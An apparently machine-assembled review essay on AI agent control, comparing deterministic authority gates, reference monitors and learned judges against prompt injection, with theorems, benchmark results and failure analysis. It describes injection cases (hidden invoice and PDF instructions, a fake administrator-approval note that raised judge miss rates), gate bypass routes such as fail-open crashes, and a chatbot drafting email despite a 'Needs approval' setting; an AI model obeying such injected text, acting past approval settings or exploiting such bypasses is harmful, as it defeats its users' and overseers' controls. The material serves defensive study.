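# Do structural guarantees in AI control remove probabilistic failure or move it elsewhere?

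## Structural guarantees, failure probabilities and the disagreement

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, edit files or spend money. A structural guarantee is a claim that the way such a system is built makes a class of actions impossible, however the model behaves. The guarantee usually relies on an authority gate, a component outside the model that applies fixed rules to allow or refuse each proposed action before it runs. Some researchers hold that a gate removes the chance of failure, while others hold that failure can still come from errors in the rules, in the gate's code or in assumptions that several safeguards share.

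### One assistant, two safeguards

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one for sending email and one for transferring money. One of the assistant's rules caps how much any single recipient can receive in a day. Suppose the user gets an invoice that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay far more than the cap into a stranger's account. The user never sees the instruction, but the model reads it with the rest of the invoice. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

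One way to stop the transfer is to train the model to refuse it, and developers have become good at this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes. No injections succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8.

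These rates are low, but failure is still probabilistic. A model with a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would get through 129 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure about one time in twenty. If each campaign has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who runs a hundred unrelated campaigns has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The other way is to take the decision away from the model. Instead of calling the bank, the assistant fills in a request with a recipient and an amount. A short program adds the amount to what that recipient has already received today, compares the total with the cap, and either forwards the request or drops it. No rule in the program permits a transfer that would exceed the cap, and the hidden line in the invoice cannot change that. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines this kind of gate as a function of the tool's name, its arguments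 and the current state of the database. The function makes no calls to a language model and returns either allow or reject.

A gate can also require a step that only a person can take. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an outside client asks for results from an unreleased product. The gate releases them only if the system's event record contains a vice-president's approval, so the model cannot get past the check by rephrasing.

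Some rules can't be checked with arithmetic or a lookup. Ray's assistant must also never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is simple, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes a judge. A judge is a language model or other learned classifier that decides whether an action is acceptable, and it sometimes errs. A gate that relies on a judge therefore takes on the judge's error rate.

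### The reference monitor

The design behind authority gates is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Many of these people could write programs for it, so the panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and asked what would contain that user's programs.

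*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the reference monitor, an enforcement point that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must run on every reference, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests to cover it completely, which the study equated with being capable of proof. Security engineers call the second requirement complete mediation, meaning that no relevant action can bypass the monitor.

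Anderson showed how Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

Anderson did not put much trust in testing by attack either. A hired team that breaks in may still have missed other flaws, and if it fails to break in, the security of the system remains unknown. The same reasoning applies to a model that has withstood 129 scenarios, and it is a large part of why a mechanism small enough to check in full is appealing.

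The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work for the guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies this idea to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component outside the base, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The base contains the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the reference monitor and the policy itself. For the payments assistant, it would also include the clock that decides when a day ends, the running total for each recipient and whatever keeps the bank password from the model.

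The reference monitor in the 1972 study also depended on the assumptions that every user was correctly identified, the machine and its terminals were physically protected, communications were protected, and the hardware worked.

### Demands, failure rates and layers

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to act to prevent harm. Unlike an ordinary invoice, the invoice with the hidden line is a demand. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard fails on a randomly selected demand.

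The term fits a trained model easily, since a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. It can look out of place for a deterministic gate, which always gives the same answer to the same request in the same state. But chance still enters through the demands that happen to arrive. Suppose the program that enforces the cap ignores the currency field, so that 500 pounds passes a limit meant as 500 dollars. The gate then fails on every demand of that form and on no others. If one forbidden transfer in a thousand has that form, the probability of failure on demand is 0.001. Once an attacker knows about the flaw and can choose the currency, it is close to 1. (The chance that a gate contains any such flaw at all is a separate quantity, the probability of imperfection.)

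Designers rarely rely on one safeguard. They stack several, a practice called defence in depth, and the argument for it is a multiplication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form: if layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, put numbers to it. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten leave

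$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or one in ten billion. Ten poor safeguards beat one decent safeguard by a factor of a hundred million.

That gain depends entirely on failure independence. The chance that safeguards A and B both fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. This second probability equals B's ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent. Dung and Mai also work out the opposite extreme, in which the ten techniques always fail together. The combined risk is then 0.1, the same as with one technique.

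Even a small overlap between the layers' failures makes the multiplied figure far too low. If one demand in a thousand defeats all ten layers, the combined risk cannot fall below 0.001, which is ten million times the figure from multiplication. Such overlap occurs in practice. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports on two judges that each missed 10.5 percent of forbidden actions. Together they would have missed 1.1 percent if their failures were independent, but they missed 5.2 percent.

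A gate with a true failure probability of zero would avoid this problem. The layers cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so a single layer with zero failure probability brings the whole stack's failure probability to zero, whether or not the layers are independent. If the gate's failure probability is merely small, the other layers improve on it only to the extent that they catch what it misses, which again depends on how independent their failures are.

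### "Cannot" against "moved elsewhere"

The strongest case for "cannot" comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) starts from how a language model takes in text. The model receives the owner's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the invoice as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text it computes with. An attacker can copy anything in the stream that marks where a token came from, because a label such as "system" is also made of tokens. A model that learns to separate commands from data must therefore rely on their content, some of which the attacker writes.

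Bhattarai and Vu compare this with attacks on databases, where attackers typed commands into fields meant for data. The lasting remedy was to send commands and data through separate channels, while filters for suspicious input only lowered the risk. They argue that training agents also only lowers the risk, and that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance", since one successful attack can be enough to leak a password. Their Command Gate puts the decision to allow an action outside the model, and they prove that, if the gate is correctly implemented, no model output can cause a denied action to run.

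The argument against relying on training is that some attack will succeed with non-zero probability. This holds whether the probability is 2 percent or one in a billion, so the argument is weaker in this respect than it first looks. Bhattarai and Vu claim that their gate provides authorization security, meaning that forbidden actions do not run, but they do not claim overall safety. A user with permission to send email can still send a harmful email.

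Those who say that the failure has moved can accept the theorem. They focus on its conditions, and much of their evidence comes from people who build such systems.

Some of the risk moves to the specification, the written rules that the gate enforces, because these may differ from what its owners want. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which describes commitments that agents cannot break, gives the example of a record that a payment was within budget, which does not establish that the service charged no extra fees. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI coding agents wrote security software and a proof tool checked it. The paper describes the remaining risk as "a correct proof of a wrong specification".

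Risk also moves into the code that enforces the guarantees and the routes that bypass it. The guarantees in *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, depend on the policy being correct and on agents having no other path to their tools and storage. In a real company, an agent may already hold credentials that give it another path. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are fail-open, meaning that if a gate's own code raises an error, the original action goes ahead as if the gate had approved it. The builders chose this so that faulty gates would not block legitimate work.

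Dung and Mai argue that no safety technique can be arbitrarily reliable, because people write the code and physical devices break down. Even a mathematical guarantee may use too narrow a definition of safety. Some of these weaknesses can also affect several safeguards at once. If the payment gate and a separate fraud monitor read the same table of past transfers, corrupted data in that table can make both fail.

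### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether structural guarantees "work" may be arguing about any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether any uncertainty remains, whether there is less of it than before, and whether what remains is easier to find and fix.

There is little real disagreement that some uncertainty remains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for enforcement outside the model and states that the resulting guarantees depend on the policy, a correctly working trusted base and complete mediation. Ray uses "certified" only for enforcement relative to predicates that the theory takes as error-free, or for a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions, and adds that it does not mean "universal semantic safety". Bhattarai and Vu's theorem is also conditional, as is every claim that something "cannot" happen.

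Moving the possibility of failure elsewhere can still change the total risk. Moving a decision from a model, which an attacker can approach with endless different wordings, to a few lines of arithmetic could reduce the failure rate a thousandfold. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly argues that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, cannot eliminate every risk but removes whole classes of vulnerability, whereas patching removes single instances. The total risk could also rise. An owner who believes that overspending is impossible may raise the cap and stop reading the statements, and a currency bug could then cost more than the occasional mistake by a model trusted only with small sums. Comparing the total risk of the two arrangements requires their failure rates on the same demands and the size of the losses.

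Separately, explicit rules have a clear advantage in making the remaining failures easier to find and fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives three reasons. A person can trace a refusal to the rule behind it. Engineers can check the rules and the enforcement code against a specification instead of relying only on tests of known attacks. Tightening a rule also preserves earlier refusals. If the owner lowers the cap from 500 to 300 and changes nothing else, the gate still refuses every transfer it refused before, whereas another round of training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its earlier refusals.

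These advantages are greatest for faults in the code and smallest for omissions in the rules. When a gate with an incomplete rule lets a harmful transfer through, it raises no alarm and logs the transfer as compliant. *The Prover Is the Judge* relies on a human reviewer to catch such omissions by comparing the specification with the standard it is supposed to express.

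## How an authority gate works and what its proof covers

The Command Gate that Bhattarai and Vu proposed in February 2026 runs only the types of action listed by whoever deploys the agent. Their example is a research assistant with six action types: retrieve search results, read a document, summarize a document, write to memory, send an email, and declassify data (remove a secrecy label from it). Each type has its own parameters. For example, an email needs a recipient, a subject and a body.

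Bhattarai and Vu write the whole scheme as

$$\mathcal{F} = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{P}, \sigma),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the finite list of action types, $\mathcal{T}$ fixes the types of the parameters and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of policy rules. The last part, $\sigma$, is the authorization function. It takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns either allow or deny. The context includes the user's identity, the current session, the labels on the data and what each tool can do.

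A request goes through three phases. In the propose phase, the model writes a structured request that uses an action type from the list. In the decide phase, an ordinary program evaluates $\sigma$. If the result is allow, a trusted program called an adapter translates the request into a real call to the mail server or the database in the execute phase, so the model never writes that call.

Suppose the assistant retrieves a PDF with hidden text telling it to email out the user's private login key, and the model follows the instruction. It proposes an email to the attacker with the subject "summary" and the key in the body. The checker finds that the key is labeled "confidential" and was not declassified before the request, so it blocks the email. A log records the refusal and the labels that caused it. The attack could have been stopped sooner by another rule, under which the assistant may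 not read confidential material when the latest input is untrusted until the user confirms.

The checker could stop the email without recognising an attack, provided that the key had the right label, the label followed the key into the body of the email, and the policy had a strict rule about declassification. Declassification is itself one of the actions the model can propose. If the policy let the model declassify the key at its own request, the hidden text could include an instruction to declassify the key first, and the email would then go out.

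### What Theorem 4.1 proves

Theorem 4.1 applies to a gate whose authorization function is "correctly implemented", which Bhattarai and Vu explain as meaning that it is deterministic, checks every action and uses no language model. With such a gate, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to run that is outside $\mathcal{A}$ or for which $\sigma$ returns deny.

The theorem has a short proof. Suppose some action ran. By complete mediation, it went through the gate. The gate runs only what $\sigma$ allows, and $\sigma$ can allow only actions in $\mathcal{A}$, so the action was in $\mathcal{A}$ and $\sigma$ allowed it. The proof doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so it also covers a model that an attacker fully controls.

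The same proof works for almost any $\sigma$. A function that always returns allow satisfies the theorem, because it never denies anything. So does a function that uses a judge, as long as nothing runs without the judge's approval. Bhattarai and Vu have a good reason to exclude judges, since an attacker can try to persuade a judge, but the proof doesn't use that exclusion. Excluding judges improves the match between the actions $\sigma$ denies and the actions the owner wants denied, which the theorem doesn't cover.

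Complete mediation also depends on the whole system around $\sigma$, because the agent may have a second route to the mail server even if the code for $\sigma$ is flawless. Bhattarai and Vu name five parts of that system that have to work: the parser that reads requests, the policy engine, the program that attaches and checks labels, the adapters and the log. They set targets for a finished system, including no forbidden actions on attack benchmarks and fewer than 5 percent of legitimate actions blocked, but they report no measurements.

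If $C$ stands for the event that the whole condition holds, then

$$P(\text{a denied action runs}) = P(\text{a denied action runs} \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C) \le P(\text{not } C).$$

The theorem sets the other term, for the case where $C$ holds, to zero. The remaining uncertainty about denied actions comes from how likely $C$ is to fail and what happens when it does.

Few builders have tried to prove that the condition holds. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Eleven state their policies in a formal language, but none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that these mostly relied on asking the user or on a model that reviewed actions. A setting that looks like a gate can depend on a model's judgment. The Claude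 chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval".

Bhattarai and Vu also write that adversarial text cannot influence $\sigma$. This is true of the function itself, but the model still supplies its parameters, and the model's earlier actions change the context. An attacker can look for a series of permitted actions that together cause harm. In the PDF example, the attacker could use the hidden text to request a misleading summary instead of the key, and the gate would allow it because summarizing is permitted.

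Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit, since they claim authorization security, not overall safety. They add that deciding whether an arbitrary action is safe runs into undecidable problems, which no program can answer correctly in every case. Their gate enforces policies that people have written, and they expect conservative policies to block some legitimate work.

### The claim that learned filters can always be forged

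Bhattarai and Vu base an impossibility claim, Theorem 3.3, on their point about the single stream of tokens. They claim that if a model can tell where a passage came from only by its content, an attacker can get past any learned separation of commands from data, because there is some untrusted text that the model has a non-zero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. They apply the same reasoning to a second model that guards the first, if it reads the same stream.

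The proof sketch is sound for one case, where an attacker can reproduce the exact token stream in which the owner gives an order. A filter that receives only tokens must treat identical streams identically, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's copy from the owner's order.

An attacker who plants a PDF, however, writes only a stretch of tokens in the middle of the stream. A filter that accepted commands only from the first 500 tokens, where the owner's instructions are, would block any command in the PDF. The sketch assumes that the attacker can cross any boundary a model learns, but proving this requires further premises.

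Other papers supply such premises, and each gets a narrower result. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) addresses the objection about position by showing that untrusted text still enters the computation that produces the next word, even if the model knows exactly where each token sits. This establishes that the text has influence, but not that an attack would succeed. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass unchanged, then at least one prompt exactly on the threshold of harm also passes unchanged. The result does not cover filters that can reject prompts.

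*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to open. If such puzzles exist, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, because only the model runs long enough to open the puzzle. The proof shows only that such models can exist, and a deployed model may not be one of them.

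Even a complete proof would show only that the model has a non-zero probability of producing a forbidden request. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every continuation some probability, so it could produce such a request with no attacker present.

The premise about a single unmarked stream could also change. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a model that tags each token with one of four numbers, according to its source, before the first layer of computation. An attacker can't type this number because it isn't text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* accepts that its theorem doesn't apply to such a tag if the tag survives every layer. *Origin Is All You Need* notes that standard transformer operations don't guarantee this survival. The model must also learn to act on the tag.

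The forgeability argument therefore supports only the claim that training on an unmarked stream gives no guarantee. Theorem 4.1 does not depend on this argument. A working gate blocks a denied email whether injections succeed against the model one time in fifty or never.

### The same boundary in CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

Three designs from 2025 put a similar check between the model and its tools, differing mainly in what they check. CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The other extracts values, such as an address, from untrusted material but cannot send instructions to the planner. An interpreter runs the plan, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against fixed policies before each tool call. The interpreter is part of the trusted base,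 and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features inherited from Python make it hard to analyse.

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. To keep the planning model's context trusted, FIDES stores untrusted text in variables that the model can pass along without reading. It can also send an isolated model a yes-or-no question about the text, which limits an attacker's influence on the answer to a single bit.

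On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, an unprotected agent suffered 152 successful attacks, while FIDES with policy checks on suffered none. Costa and colleagues had labelled every data field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. This is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but the experiment did not test whether a deployer would label the data correctly. The formal guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who watches which tools the agent calls may still infer some of what it read.

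*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool names and arguments against explicit rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes these rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed, they take effect automatically. Any revision that allows new calls needs approval, so a manipulated model can't expand the agent's permissions on its own.

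In tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, even though the test setup approved every widening of the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each widening, the share fell to zero. Enforcement was deterministic in both setups, so the difference came from the rules. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as text that tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

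### Gates on airline bookings

Gates can also help when nobody is attacking. In July 2026, *Reason Less, Verify More* reported tests on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests about their bookings. The agent has the airline's rules in writing, but the booking tools don't enforce all of them. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow it to cancel, the tool cancels it and reports no error. Silent errors of this kind made up 78 percent of the observed failures of GPT-4o mini, a small model.

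The researchers added four gates, which blocked ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that broke the pricing rules, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to records that the agent had not yet read. Each of 50 tasks ran five times, with a second model playing the customer, and the benchmark scored each run by the final state of the database. The success rate rose from 29.6 percent without gates to 42.0 percent with them. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave 30.8 and 43.1 percent. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. A larger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

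The researchers attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. Both gates are deterministic, so the baggage gate repeated the same mistake consistently. The researchers also removed gates one at a time from a set of five. Only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, by just 2 points, so this is weaker evidence of its importance than the count of correct blocks.

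In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the cancellation gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without it in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking record, which the customer's story does not change.

Even with the gates, GPT-4o mini failed 58 percent of the time. In one task, the gate refused it repeatedly and it never found a permitted alternative. Some of the gain may come from the explanation given with each refusal, since the researchers did not test refusals without one. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to develop them. The gates brought no improvement on a set of retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules.

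### Stalls, and what happens when a gate crashes

A refusal prevents one action and leaves the task unfinished. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that label-based gates such as FIDES lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the labels forbid.

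The comparison changes if a person is available to approve blocked actions. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before any consequential step, while a label-based gate requires it only when it cannot show that the step complies with the policy. Kolluri and colleagues found that a basic gate cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Their own design also lets a user endorse a whole email with ten to-do items instead of approving ten separate actions. But endorsing the email marks everything in it as trusted, including any hidden instructions.

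Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, put this trade into a formula. They model software development as a series of stages. At stage $i$ an agent introduces a defect with probability $p_i$, and work cannot continue until several validators, which may themselves be language models, have reviewed it. Let $m$ be the chance that all the validators miss a defect and $r$ the chance that attempts to repair a detected defect fail. Then

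$$P_{\text{silent}} \le \sum_i p_i\,m, \qquad P_{\text{stall}} \le \sum_i p_i\,(1-m)\,r.$$

A silent failure is a defect that ships unnoticed, and a stall is work that stops to wait for a person. Without enforcement, the model has no stalls and every defect ships. Enforcement turns most silent failures into repairs or visible stalls.

Prifti and colleagues estimate that this reduces failures roughly fivefold. They assume five stages, each with a 10 percent chance of a defect, and three validators that each miss 20 percent of defects. In 30 percent of reviews the validators share a blind spot and act as one, and repairs fail 10 percent of the time. These values give $m = 0.0656$ and the following totals:

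| | Silent failures | Stalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforced review | 41% | 0% | 41% |
| Enforced review | 3.3% | 4.7% | 8.0% |

The fivefold figure counts stalls as failures. Silent failures alone fall about twelvefold. Prifti and colleagues call the input values illustrative. Their simulated figure of 5.6 comes from the same model with errors that spread from stage to stage, so it does not independently confirm the result.

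The comparison also treats the unenforced process as having no checks. Much of the gain therefore comes from having three reviewers rather than from making the review impossible to skip. If an unenforced agent called the same reviewers nine times out of ten, the same formulas would give a total failure rate of about 12 percent, compared with 8 percent under enforcement.

An experiment on 191 real software bugs supports the same conclusion. Agents fixed 49.2 percent of the bugs when they had the method as written instructions, 59.7 percent when a plain script ran the checks and sent faulty work back, and 60.7 percent with the enforcement engine. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable. The engine ran without hard stops here because an automatic benchmark scores a stall as a failure. The experiment therefore could not measure what a hard gate adds when a person can resolve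 the stall.

A gate can also crash before it returns a decision. The airline gates fail open when this happens, which was reasonable for a benchmark with no attacker but breaks the condition of Theorem 4.1. Any input that crashes such a gate bypasses it, and an attacker who finds one, perhaps a date in a format the code can't read, can reuse it.

A gate that fails closed refuses whenever it cannot decide. This preserves the guarantee, but a crash then stalls the system, and a faulty or hostile component can stop everything. In a simulation by Prifti and colleagues with five validators, a single validator that always objected blocked all legitimate work under all four voting rules they tried. Delaying a bank transfer by an hour may do little harm, but when an agent's job is to freeze a stolen card, blocking the action can itself cause the loss.

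## Which rules a gate can enforce exactly

Besides obeying the daily transfer cap and the ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, Ray's assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A gate with correct records can enforce the cap and the revocation rule without error. The email rule is harder to enforce because it depends on a judge.

### Rules that a program can check

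When the assistant proposes to transfer an amount $v$ to recipient $k$ on day $w$, the gate checks whether

$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c,$$

where $\text{spent}_{k,w}$ is the amount that the recipient has already received that day and $c$ is the cap. If the cap is 500 dollars and a recipient has already received 300 today, the gate allows a transfer of 200 and blocks one of 250. The revocation rule needs only one stored bit, which the gate sets when the user revokes access.

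A violation of either rule happens at a definite moment. The record of the assistant's actions up to that moment proves the violation, and nothing the assistant does later can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, and they call the record that proves the violation a bad prefix. ("Safety" is a technical term here. A rule that every email must be rude would also be a safety property.)

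Ray counts a rule as enforceable only if a gate can be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals ever leads to a bad prefix. It is transparent if, whenever all the proposed actions comply with the rule, it passes them all unchanged. Both conditions are needed because a gate could be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

Let $P$ be the set of action sequences that comply with the rule, and let $\text{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite records that contain no bad prefix. Ray's Theorem 1 covers any rule that at least one sequence satisfies:

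$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \text{Good}(P) \in \text{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

$\text{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is the collection of sets that a machine with finitely many internal states, a few slots for stored data, and counters (such as the running total for each recipient) can recognise. $\mathcal{T}$ fixes the tests the machine can apply to data, and $\Pi$ is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts it can look up. In words, a deterministic gate can exactly enforce the safety properties that its memory and tests can track, and no other rules. A gate that could store values but not count couldn't enforce the cap.

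One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the machine alongside the assistant and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. Every sequence that violates a safety property starts with a bad prefix, so the gate blocks every violation, and it never blocks a compliant sequence.

The other half shows that a gate cannot exactly enforce any rule outside this class. If a rule is not a safety property, some infinite sequence of actions violates it even though every finite prefix of that sequence could still be extended into a compliant one. At each step, the record so far could still belong to a compliant sequence, so transparency requires the gate to allow the next action. The gate therefore allows the entire violating sequence.

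The theorem assumes the facts in $\Pi$ are correct. If $\Pi$ included a correct answer to "does this email contain personal information?", the email rule would be as enforceable as the cap. The theorem therefore rules out failure only in the step that applies the rule, and whatever supplies the facts can still be wrong.

Supplying the facts can be difficult even without a judge. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an app that checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The user then edits a required field, so the record describes a draft that no longer exists. They prove that a sound guard may accept an action only if the action is acceptable in every situation that matches what the guard observes. The guard can accept exactly the acceptable actions only if no two situations that look the same to it require opposite decisions. Suppose the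 bank reports transfers an hour late, so a recorded total of 300 dollars could mean the recipient has received 300 or 500. A sound gate must then assume 500 and block some transfers that the cap permits.

### Rules about what must eventually happen

No gate can exactly enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed." If the assistant pays a supplier and no confirmation has come after a year, one could still arrive later. No finite record can prove a violation, so the rule is not a safety property.

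If the gate allows the first payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that would have been confirmed a minute later. Substituting another action does not help, since an equivalent payment creates the same problem and a different action changes what the assistant was doing.

Earlier research on program monitoring solved this with an edit automaton, which holds the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. This works only if the payment can wait. Ray's gate must allow or block an irreversible action before it happens, and cannot hold it for later release.

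The owner can often replace such a rule with a safety property, for example "no payment before the user confirms the recipient's details" or "after a payment, do nothing else until its confirmation arrives". The gate enforces the second property by refusing every other action until the confirmation arrives. This does not ensure that the confirmation will arrive, and an assistant that pays and then stops forever still complies.

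A rule language can also become too powerful to analyse. An owner would like to know whether their rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule set if the language includes two counters that can rise and fall and that rules can test for zero, because two such counters can simulate any computer. A program can answer it if the language is restricted so that totals only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. The restricted language can still express both the cap and the revocation rule.

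*NOMOS* (2026) has a similar restriction for practical reasons. It compiles written policies into gates stored as data instead of program code, and enforces them without a language model. Before a gate is used, *NOMOS* can use the rule and the tools' declared inputs to check that the gate can work, and then replay existing transcripts through it.

### When the gate depends on a judge

For the email rule, the gate has to rely on a judge that scores each email, and it blocks emails that score above a threshold. The miss rate $\beta$ is the share of violating emails that the gate allows. The false-block rate $\alpha$ is the share of compliant emails that it blocks. A lower threshold reduces $\beta$ but raises $\alpha$.

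Here is an invented example. A judge sorts emails to unapproved recipients into four grades of suspicion. Of the emails that contain personal information, 80 percent get the grade "high", 15 percent "medium", 4 percent "low" and 1 percent "minimal". Of the harmless emails, the shares are 2, 13, 35 and 50 percent. The gate can then choose among these settings:

| Grades blocked | Violations missed | Harmless emails blocked |
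|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 2% |
| High and medium | 5% | 15% |
| High, medium and low | 1% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

The table adds blocked grades in the order that stops the most violations for a given number of harmless emails blocked. A violating email is 40 times as likely as a harmless one to be graded "high" (80 percent against 2). The ratio is about 1.2 for "medium", 0.11 for "low" and 0.02 for "minimal". The gate can also achieve results between those of two rows by randomly blocking only some of the emails with a given grade.

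This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, which Ray's Theorem 2 applies to gates. For each miss rate $\beta$, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate, $\text{roc}(\beta)$. No gate that uses the same information can go below it, however it combines or wraps the judge's scores. More information can help; for example, a judge that could look up the names in a customer database might separate the two kinds of email better.

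Small miss rates also add up. If the assistant attempts $H$ violating emails and the judge's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

Keeping the chance of at least one miss in 50 attempts below 5 percent requires a miss rate of about 0.1 percent. To reach that rate in the example, the gate would have to block every email in the first three grades and nine-tenths of those graded "minimal", which would block 95 percent of harmless emails. The cap's gate makes no errors, however many attempts are made, as long as its totals are correct.

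### A certificate that blocking everything satisfies

A gate with a fallible judge can still have a statistical guarantee. Ray uses conformal risk control, a method that sets the threshold from a sample of known violations. If new violations resemble the sample, the chance of missing one is at most a chosen limit $\delta$, averaged over the possible samples. The method assumes nothing about how the judge's scores are distributed. For a task with $H$ steps, it can keep the chance of any violation below $\delta$ by limiting the chance at each step to $\delta/H$.

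The guarantee covers misses only. A gate that blocks every email misses nothing, so it always qualifies. With a small sample, the method may have no other option. If the sample has $n$ violations and a threshold would miss $k$ of them, the method accepts the threshold only if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

Even if a judge misses nothing in the sample, the sample must contain at least 19 known violations to support a limit of 5 percent. For a task with 20 steps and the same overall limit, it must contain at least 399.

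Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Ray used half of the data to set the threshold and the other half to test it. At a limit of 5 percent, every judge blocked everything, because half of 35 is only 17 or 18 violations, too few under the formula for even a perfect judge to avoid this. At 10 percent, a judge built on the Gemma-2-9B model missed 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate instructions, and this overblocking does reflect the judge's ability. These were isolated instructions, not emails in context, so the rates could be quite different in a real assistant.

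The drawback also appeared when Ray ran an agent with a gate in place. Over 949 runs, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient gate blocked 12 percent of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction small enough to be due to chance.

Blocking an action can change what the agent does next. In 389 paired runs, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. The lenient gate stopped 29 such attacks, while 22 succeeded only with it in place. Ray proves that a judge's error rates on a fixed list of examples, even combined with records of the agent running without a gate, cannot in general determine how well the gated system will work.

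The guarantee also fails if an attacker writes text to fool the judge, since the new violations no longer resemble the sample. Ray added a 16-token note about administrator approval to the text the judges read. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

### Judging a whole program in advance

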